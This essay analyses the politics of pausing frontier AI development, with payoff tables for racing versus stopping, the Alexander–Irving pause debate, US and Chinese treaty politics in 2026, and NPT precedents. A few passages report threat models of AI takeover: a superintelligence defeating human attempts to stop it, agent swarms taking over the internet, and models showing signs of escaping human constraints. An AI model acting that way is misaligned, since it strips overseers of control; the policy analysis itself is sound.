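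Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anyone who built superintelligence with today's methods would cause human extinction, whatever their nationality or intentions. Developers cannot choose precisely what goals modern AI systems acquire in training. If a superintelligence's goals conflicted with human survival, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it could defeat any human attempt to stop it.

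If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a state gains nothing by winning the race, so the fear of losing is no longer a reason to race. That doesn't mean a state should stop alone. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance researchers have drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. It also warns that a treaty with too few members would slow down the most careful states while reckless ones pressed ahead. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Yudkowsky says he wants enough major powers to be willing to "halt the suicide race, worldwide" that no country falls behind by agreeing.

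The two camps agree that a lone halt by the United States would probably fail to stop superintelligence. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether China would keep an agreement. The likelihood of catastrophe is especially hard to settle. Roussel and colleagues used 15%, Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain under present methods, and Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

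### A worked decision

An invented example shows how much these estimates matter. Suppose a government must decide whether to race or stop, and its rival will certainly race if the government does. The government values a catastrophe at −100 and domination by its rival at −20. If both countries build the technology safely and finish level, each gains 5, and if both stop, each gets 0.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Result if there is none | Expected result for the government |
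|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | none | 0 | 0 |
| The government stops, the rival continues | 10% | −20 | −28 |
| Both race | 20% | 5 | −16 |

If the government stops and the rival continues, the government faces a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of losing 20, for an expected value of −10 − 18 = −28. If both race, it faces a 20% chance of losing 100 and an 80% chance of gaining 5, for an expected value of −20 + 4 = −16. On these numbers, the suicide-pact argument succeeds if the rival is certain to continue, because racing is better by 12 even though it doubles the chance of catastrophe.

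That argument, however, assumes the rival is certain to continue. If the chance that the rival continues is *p*, stopping has an expected result of −28*p*, while racing still gives −16. Stopping is therefore better when *p* is below 16/28, or about 57%. A government that thinks its rival equally likely to stop or continue should stop, even without a treaty.

Racing can also be too dangerous whatever the rival does. If a race by both countries carries a catastrophe risk of *r*, racing gives a payoff of 5 − 105*r*. Assuming the risk from a lone builder stays at 10%, this falls below the −28 from stopping while the rival races once *r* passes about 31%. Stopping is then better even if the rival is certain to race, because a second racer adds so much risk. Abraham and colleagues' model rules this case out by assumption.

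The answer also depends on how bad domination would be. Someone who thinks living under a rival's AI would be as bad as extinction would rate it 100 instead of 20, and should stop only if the chance that the rival continues is below 16%. Someone who rates it below about 7 should stop even if the rival is certain to continue. Much of the argument about China is about this number, although the participants rarely give one.

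Dodge and Hochberg would probably object that one country could win the race, since they expect American controls to keep the United States ahead. Suppose racing left the government dominant, and it valued dominance at 20. Racing would then be worth −4, and stopping would be better only if the chance that the rival continued was below about 14%. Both countries stopping would still be better than racing, so this government should refuse to stop alone but accept a treaty it trusted.

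A government that saw little danger would refuse even that. With the original gain of 5 for finishing level, racing beats a halt by both countries when the risk of catastrophe in a race is below about 5%. No inspection system could persuade such a government to join, because it would prefer to race even if everyone kept the treaty.

Yudkowsky and Soares's view corresponds to very different numbers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 95% whether one country builds or both do. Racing then gives −94.75, and stopping while the rival continues gives −96. Stopping achieves almost nothing if the rival continues, which is why MIRI wants a treaty. But racing is so little better than stopping alone that stopping is the better bet unless the rival is about 99% certain to continue.

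### Restraint that ends if the rival does not follow

The government could also stop for a limited time and resume if the rival carried on. Suppose the ground lost during the delay would lower its payoff from racing by 2. The government gets 0 if the rival stops too, but if the rival continues, it rejoins the race and gets −18. Stopping temporarily is then better than racing from the start unless the rival is more than 89% likely to continue.

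The threat to resume also gives the rival a reason to stop. Suppose the rival faces the same losses and would gain 20 by finishing alone. If the government stops for good, the rival can expect 8 from continuing (a 90% chance of gaining 20, less a 10% chance of losing 100) and 0 from stopping, so it continues. If the rival knows that the government will resume, continuing leads to a race worth −16, so stopping is better.

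This works only if the rival believes the threat and sees roughly the same danger. A rival that put the risk below 5% would race. One that could continue in secret would still expect 8, so the offer also depends on detection. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report on this problem by a working group led by two Berkeley professors. The group assumes that leaders would stop if they were confident that others had, and it proposes replacing the chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run approved ones.

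Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The country would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long safety would take. He thinks making the risk very low would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone could not provide enough time.

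Smaller steps are easier to take but have less effect. Amodei has committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of this length, kept up throughout the approach to superintelligence, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It also estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects this figure is slightly low. A company or country could take such a step without losing much, almost regardless of what its rivals did, so rivals would learn little from it about whether a real halt was on offer.

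### What Alexander and Irving disagree about

Much of the public argument confuses a halt by one country with a halt by several. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger read by many AI safety researchers, mocks this confusion in the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes a pause that the United States and China would both observe and monitor, and an opponent keeps answering that a unilateral pause would let China win.

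The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue tries to supply better objections, such as that China might refuse or cheat, and then answers them. The supporter argues that China has more reason than the United States to want a pause because it is losing the race. (Dodge and Hochberg start from the same fact and conclude that China's interest is a trick.) The supporter adds that each country could monitor the other's data centres, perhaps less intrusively than nuclear inspectors work, and that both could keep running the AI systems they already had. The opponent engages with none of these arguments. The supporter also says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and promises to criticise anyone who does.

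By October 2026, Alexander was criticising people who think the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if others go on racing (*Against SURA*, 2026). His full definition, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), covers companies, their employees and countries. A country that took this view would ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expected China to continue.

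Alexander still prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A and hopes would last for decades. Under Plan C, his fallback, companies serious about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would stay ahead for as long as possible, then agree among themselves to pause when they were close to superintelligence. They would use their joint lead, perhaps two months or six, to do alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, and release the result just before less careful competitors caught up. Alexander admits that this is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan without a global pause.

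In Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander's argument, Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on carrying out Plan C well, and careful companies would give up that chance if they simply stopped. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that the global pause may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that modest unilateral steps would damage Plan C, and thinks they might even help it. Decker sides with Alexander, arguing that safety work takes money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

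Three days after Alexander's post, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), which argues that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition with competitors, and it can tighten the definition later as others join.

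This unilateral pause is not SURA as Alexander defines it, because it includes a plan in case it fails. Both writers want a mutual pause, and both would have the company resume building if the others kept racing. But Alexander would have the careful companies keep their lead until others agree to stop with them, while Irving would have one of them stop first and see who follows.

Which is better depends partly on how competitors would respond to a company that stopped, and on when a lead is most useful. Alexander wants to save it for the end, when AI systems could do much of the alignment research. A company with a two-month lead that paused for two months now would have no lead left for Plan C, only whatever its reassigned researchers had learned. A company with a six-month lead would keep most of it after a one-month trial.

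Irving also rejects the idea that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. A conditional promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies do not usually do. His own proposal has the same difficulty, since a company that had paused would have to decide whether its competitors had done enough. If one competitor slowed down and another kept quiet, executives would disagree about whether this was progress or a reason to restart.

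Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026) argues that the plan is equivalent to an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who think they are the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side. Buterin prefers rules that would still make the world better if everyone followed them. The suicide-pact argument fails this test, since Beijing can use it as easily as Washington. In the worked example, if both governments accept the argument, each ends up with −16 when both could have had 0. That is a strong reason to seek a treaty, but it does not settle what either government should do if the other refuses.

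Alexander, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), replies that he does favour bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

Most of this dispute concerns companies, and some of the arguments change when a government does the pausing. A company that stops alone loses ground to both domestic and foreign competitors. A government can stop every company on its territory at once, so Decker's worry about the companies in second and third place would then apply mainly to foreign ones. Unlike a company, a government can also negotiate with Beijing and restrict chip exports while it waits. By the estimate Finke uses, the United States could use about seven months of lead to try this.

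## Who inside a country pushes for withdrawal, and who can stop it?

A treaty can benefit a country as a whole and still lose the support of the people who decide whether to keep it. Presidents, legislators, companies and voters weigh the same agreement differently. Each political system has its own rules about who has a say in joining a treaty, and the rules for leaving may differ.

### Bargaining at two tables

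A leader who negotiates a treaty has to satisfy foreign governments while also winning the support of anyone at home who can block the deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Those able to block the deal may include a legislature with a formal vote, or an army, a ministry or a trade union whose cooperation the deal requires.

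Putnam calls all the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two countries can agree only on terms that lie in both their win-sets.

In an invented example, two countries are dividing 100 units of computing power under a joint cap. The first country's legislature would approve any share of 40 or more, and the second country would accept 35 or more. The first country can therefore end up with anything from 40 to 65. If its legislature becomes more hostile and insists on at least 55, the country's share must fall between 55 and 65. If the legislature insists on 70, no deal is possible.

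A hostile legislature can help a government bargain over a treaty, as well as make the treaty harder to ratify. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. But President Carter also had to get those votes, and his White House offered public works projects and other inducements to win over wavering senators.

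Using the Senate in this way has a drawback, because a partner that doubts the Senate will approve a deal will ask for more in return or look for another partner. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its promise approved at home. Barrett's and Gan's models cover only voluntary defection. Penalties can deter a government that is tempted to cheat, but they are much less effective when a government wants to comply but has lost the vote. Other countries may also struggle to tell which kind of defection has occurred, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

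A legislature's demands depend partly on what happens without a deal. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. A country that leads in AI and expects to stay ahead is in a similar position, unless its politicians think the AI race itself is dangerous.

Domestic criticism of arms control usually comes from only one side. Hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the rival's weapons too deeply, so each concession to the rival loses votes. On other subjects, a foreign government may find allies inside the country it is bargaining with. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Both policies already had supporters inside their own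 governments, but those supporters were losing the argument until other countries asked for the same policies. Putnam concluded that neither foreign pressure nor the domestic minority would have succeeded alone.

Domestic division can even make a deal easier to reach. If 45% of legislators would accept only deal A, 45% only deal B, and 10% either one, both deals could pass with 55% of the vote, but both would fail under a two-thirds rule.

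### How the United States joins and leaves

In the United States, the president negotiates and signs a treaty but can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it.

The US president normally withdraws from a treaty simply by notifying the other parties. The Constitution contains no procedure for ending treaties, and the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice has changed. In 1798 Congress itself declared that four treaties with France were no longer binding. During the 19th century, Congress or the Senate generally authorised or instructed the president to give notice, or approved the notice afterwards. The McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899 without asking Congress, and acting without Congress became the usual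 method over the following century.

The Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had given notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing oral argument, and no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices considered it a political question for Congress and the president to resolve. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature, because Congress had not yet formally confronted the president. Only Justice William Brennan addressed the merits, siding with Carter on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise.

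The Court therefore never ruled that presidents may leave any treaty they like. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) records the view, from a July 2026 discussion among legal experts and congressional staff, that the case gives weak support for such a power. But a president can send a withdrawal notice without a court's permission, so the lack of a ruling favours the president in practice.

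In 2020 the US Justice Department claimed that the president alone has the power to withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its parties fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The first Trump administration gave notice without complying.

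Congress went further in 2023 to protect American membership of NATO. Section 1250A of that year's defence authorisation act forbids the president to suspend or end American participation in the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement, unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The Congressional Research Service describes this as the first and so far only statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. The Polish foreign policy institute PISM notes that one of the section's two sponsors was Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State.

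Nobody knows whether the statute would stop a president. Courts may be more willing to hear a case than they were in 1979, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that judges can decide whether a statute interferes with the president's constitutional powers. A president who defied the statute would probably have to show that only the president has the power to withdraw, which is hard to prove.

Finding someone entitled to sue may be harder. A plaintiff needs a specific injury, and courts have often found that members of Congress lack one. The experts at the Brookings session suggested that defence contractors with NATO contracts and Americans who work directly for NATO might qualify, though they doubted that large contractors would want to sue the administration. Lawfare explains that Congress designed Section 1250A to put itself in the strongest possible position in court. But before passing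 the bill, Congress removed language on authorising a lawsuit.

The statute may yet face a test. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). In September a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the NATO Shield Act, under which any action to withdraw would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

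Even a strong statute could not make a president cooperate. One participant in the Brookings session reported that allied governments worry less about a formal exit than about Washington withholding key appointments or blocking exercises and decisions. A president could likewise remain party to an AI treaty but refuse to staff its inspections. Section 1250A covers only the North Atlantic Treaty, so a president could also leave an AI treaty unless Congress passed a similar law.

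### Commitments that change with elections

These rules make it hard for the United States to commit to a treaty and easy for it to leave. If each presidential election had a 25% chance of producing a president who would leave an AI treaty, the treaty would have only about a 32% chance of surviving four elections. Another country considering a pause meant to last decades would therefore have little assurance that the treaty would last, even if it trusted the president who signed.

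A later US president who wanted to rejoin a treaty might again need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Some lawyers think the Senate's original consent would still be valid, but nobody has tested this. Presidents can join some agreements without a Senate vote, as with the Paris Agreement, but their successors can then leave and rejoin just as easily.

The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left again under Trump and returned under Biden (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

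Between 1945 and 2022, the United States withdrew from international organisations seven times under Democratic administrations and six times under Republican ones (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024, *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*), so party does not explain every American exit. The count covers only formal organisations, which leaves out the Paris Agreement and the arms control treaties that Trump left in his first term.

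In a parliamentary system, a prime minister with a disciplined majority can usually get a treaty approved. For this reason, Putnam expected strong party discipline to widen a country's win-set, the range of international agreements that could win approval at home. The same majority can normally support an exit too, so joining and leaving are closer in difficulty than in the United States.

A requirement to consult the legislature protects a treaty only if enough legislators want to keep it, as Britain's departure from the European Union shows. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not begin the process without Parliament's approval, which Parliament gave within two months. Participants at the Brookings session saw the ruling as an example of a mirror principle, under which leaving a treaty requires as much legislative approval as joining it. But the ruling depended on the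 rights that EU membership had created in British law, so it does not apply to most treaties.

### Do voters want to leave?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran four survey experiments, two of them just before the 2020 election, to test whether American voters reward politicians for leaving international organisations. The 1,824 respondents who passed the attention checks chose between pairs of invented candidates for president in 2028, whose policies and personal characteristics varied at random. Some candidates wanted to leave an "imperfect" international organisation, and others wanted to stay.

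Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who favoured leaving, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely and independents 4 to 5 points less likely. By comparison, candidates who wanted a stronger government role in the economy did about 8 points better than those who wanted none. Across all respondents, a promise to withdraw either made no clear difference or reduced a candidate's support. The Republican effect is less certain than the Democratic one because, in the version that showed each candidate's party, it shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for inattentive respondents.

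When the researchers asked directly, before showing any candidates, 65% of respondents preferred to stay in imperfect organisations and 35% preferred to leave.

The other two experiments tested whether a politician's reasons for leaving made a difference. In 2018 respondents read that American efforts to improve the country's trade position in an unnamed economic organisation had fallen short. Some also read one sentence in which analysts said that the organisation had reduced national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Support for withdrawal was 12% without such a sentence and 25% with one. The three reasons had similar effects.

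In the 2020 version, a candidate boasted of having taken the United States out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Adding that these bodies did not advance American interests increased approval of the policy by about 6%, mainly because of independents. But a mundane reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move, produced results statistically indistinguishable from these on three of the four measures. Some respondents may have reacted to hearing a reason, whatever it was.

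A president who wanted to leave an AI treaty could easily appeal to national security, especially if there were signs China was cheating. The experiments suggest this would persuade some voters but not most. But none of the scenarios involved a treaty that restrained a rival, so good evidence of cheating might have a much larger effect.

Leaders also influence what their supporters want. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes evidence from the United States and Argentina that leaders who signal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement weaken public support for it, especially among their own supporters. A poll taken after a president attacks a treaty may therefore partly measure the president's influence. Presidents can also act without public demand. The Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international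 bodies, and Just Security, a law and policy site, cites several years of polling to argue that voters did not want this.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022 and found no systematic link between withdrawal and either populist or nationalist governments. Such governments have been far more common than withdrawals, and many of them do not leave any organisation. Withdrawal is more likely when a country's preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less bargaining strength later. Countries were also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement with inspections.

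These are averages across a century of mostly peaceful cooperation, and an individual leader can still matter a lot. They also come from organisations with at least three members, so they are weak evidence about a treaty between only the United States and China. But they suggest that other countries should watch whether a government's interests still match the treaty, as well as what its politicians say about sovereignty.

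### Does one exit encourage others?

A successful exit could encourage voters elsewhere to demand the same. *The Mass Politics of International Disintegration* (Walter 2019) studied withdrawals with a strong popular mandate, such as Brexit. After the Brexit referendum, anti-EU politicians called for similar votes in their own countries. The remaining members faced what Walter called an accommodation dilemma. Generous terms for Britain would preserve trade and other benefits but make leaving look attractive, while harsh terms would discourage imitation but do the remaining members some harm.

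That cost makes threats against a departing state less believable. Foreign leaders' warnings to voters before a referendum are less believable for the same reason, and they can backfire if voters resent the interference.

The evidence so far suggests that countries rarely copy each other's withdrawals. Public support for the EU rose after the Brexit vote, and when Walter was writing, no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas likewise found that exits do not usually spread from country to country. Geopolitical turmoil often causes withdrawals to cluster, as does political change that leads one country to leave several organisations.

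Withdrawal from an AI agreement between rivals might spread more easily. If the United States resumed training above a compute cap, China's government would not need public enthusiasm to follow, because it would have lost the American restraint that made its own worthwhile.

### Washington in 2026

In September 2026, several heads of leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown, and President Trump refused. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that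 they agreed. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Altman suggested Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also argued that "whoever wins AI, wins". His tone had softened by early November, when Reuters reported that he did not "mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

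Putnam began by assuming a leader whose only aim is a deal that people at home will accept. In Washington, the main obstacle to an AI agreement in 2026 has been the president's own view. A more willing president would still need 67 senators to approve a treaty, but the current one has not gone far enough for the Senate's vote to matter.

The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that hold back newer rivals. He added that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and had a selfish reason to do so because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Trump found it suspicious that business leaders would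 ask for rules that might bankrupt them.

Investors who had paid for rapid AI growth would have a strong reason to oppose a compute cap, and to lobby for withdrawal if a rival appeared to be cheating. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The same month, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. A cap would not make all this investment worthless, because companies could keep selling access to existing models.

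Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI law by September, and Garekar found lawmakers divided and without firm plans, even as public opinion of AI and data centres worsened before the midterm elections. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results show that some Americans want less construction for their own reasons, but not that voters want a treaty with China. In a negotiation, those voters could play the same role as supporters of a stimulus did in West Germany in 1978.

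A president who decided to restrain AI could take some steps without Congress. In June the administration used export control law to ban two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. But if a president imposes a restriction alone, Beijing has little assurance that the next president will keep it.

### Beijing in 2026

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the American discussion as "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Many people in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's letter was self-serving and had arrived just as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. Amodei made this interpretation easier by repeating that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China.

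Beijing also appears to see danger in AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted by Forlini, said that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries had not agreed on basics such as which models to test and how. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

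The essay and the Foreign Ministry's statement are compatible, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust a speed limit proposed by the leading company in a rival country. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to argue for restraint, but it does not commit the leadership to any particular limit.

Chinese leaders have fewer domestic opponents who could block a treaty. The Standing Committee of the national legislature formally decides whether to ratify or end important treaties, but it does not act as an independent check on the Party leadership. Putnam noted that an entrenched dictatorship cannot cite domestic opposition as convincingly as a democracy can. A lost vote or a change of ruling party is less likely to undo China's promises, but little within the country can stop the leadership from leaving a treaty.

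Even if Beijing sincerely promised to comply with an AI agreement, local officials or companies could break that promise. Local officials have strong incentives to deliver growth and investment, and they may protect a successful AI company that brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Regulators have little independence, and Chinese technology companies often have weak internal oversight. Without the central government's knowledge, a company might hide a large training run or split it into parts that each stay below a compute cap.

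Putnam would call this involuntary defection, because the Party would have failed to make Chinese companies obey the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg expect almost the opposite, that the Party would make sure the companies broke it. American intelligence agencies might find it hard to tell which had happened, and a president looking for a reason to leave might not want to wait to find out.

Pressure from the central government can work when the leadership cares enough. Compliance with the pollution rules improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local authorities. China also accepts international inspections of parts of its civil nuclear industry. Large AI training runs happen at far fewer sites than industrial pollution does, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch if they knew where the chips were.

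## Did states that stayed out of or left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gain by it?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Five had tested them by the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. All four now have weapons that the treaty forbids to nearly all its parties, but the penalties have ranged from almost none for Israel to near-total economic isolation for North Korea.

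### The bargain

The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These five may keep their weapons, but they must not help other states get them, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that they are not diverting civilian material to bombs, through inspections and other measures called safeguards. In return, the treaty confirms their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them access to equipment, materials and knowledge.

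Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, counts security among the things non-nuclear states expected to gain from the treaty, although it contains no promise to defend a state that gives up nuclear weapons.

A state that got the bomb after the treaty's 1967 cutoff must give it up to join. India first exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. South Africa accepted the condition and dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991, but India, Pakistan and Israel have not accepted it.

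Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, so a state can no longer leave quietly by waiting for it to expire.

### Three states that never joined

Israel has suffered least for staying out of the treaty. Finke notes that it is commonly believed to have had working weapons before the treaty was signed, although Israel has never confirmed having any. In 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon and that the United States would stop pressing it to join. The United States has never imposed sanctions on Israel over nuclear weapons. Staying out has mainly hurt Israel's civilian nuclear trade, and the country still has no nuclear power stations.

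India lost more by staying out. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, exempting the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. With few exceptions, India could then not buy uranium or reactors abroad. By 2008 a uranium shortage had cut the output of its nuclear power stations to roughly half their capacity.

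In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again, and Pakistan responded with its first tests later that month. An American law from 1994 required President Clinton to stop most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries and to oppose World Bank loans to them. Pakistan relied on foreign lending and came close to default, while India's larger economy suffered much less.

The sanctions began to weaken within weeks. In July Congress exempted credit for food exports, because American farmers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan, and that autumn it let the president waive much of the rest. George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Washington had already cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cut it off again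 in 1990, once Soviet troops had left.

Barrett's model of treaty membership requires a penalty that members are willing to impose, but American governments were willing to punish Pakistan only when they did not need its help with something else.

India eventually got something better than an end to sanctions, an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a nuclear deal in 2005, and the group granted the exemption in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and repeated its voluntary promise not to test. It kept the other eight free of inspection and gave up no weapons. Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others have since sold it uranium.

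India therefore has nuclear weapons and most of the civilian trade that other states received for renouncing them. This is the strongest evidence in the NPT's history that a state can gain by not signing. But India got its exemption 34 years after its first test, and largely because Washington wanted a partner against China. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and was refused, so it buys its reactors from China. The exemption also harmed the treaty. Perkovich asks how anyone can press other states to limit nuclear fuel production after powerful countries accommodated India in this way.

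It is harder to say whether the weapons made these countries safer. India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests, and several hundred soldiers died on each side. India may even have lost some of its military advantage over Pakistan, because it had a much larger army and Pakistan's bomb now limits how far India can use that army. But India's arsenal also deters China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

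### North Korea's notice and its exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing the IAEA's demand and an American–South Korean military exercise.

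North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, after talks in New York and the day before it was due to take effect. The United States assured North Korea that it would not threaten or use force, including nuclear weapons, and agreed to keep talking.

The next year, North Korea removed the spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements they needed. The fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former President Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium, and it promised to stay in the treaty. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors by a target date of 2003, and steps towards normal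 relations. An American-led consortium delivered most of the oil, often late, and never finished the reactors.

Giving notice thus won North Korea direct talks and a security assurance within three months. The oil and the promise of reactors came later, after North Korea had shown that it could soon have material for several bombs, so they were only partly a result of the notice. The United States gained too, because Yongbyon produced no new plutonium for eight years.

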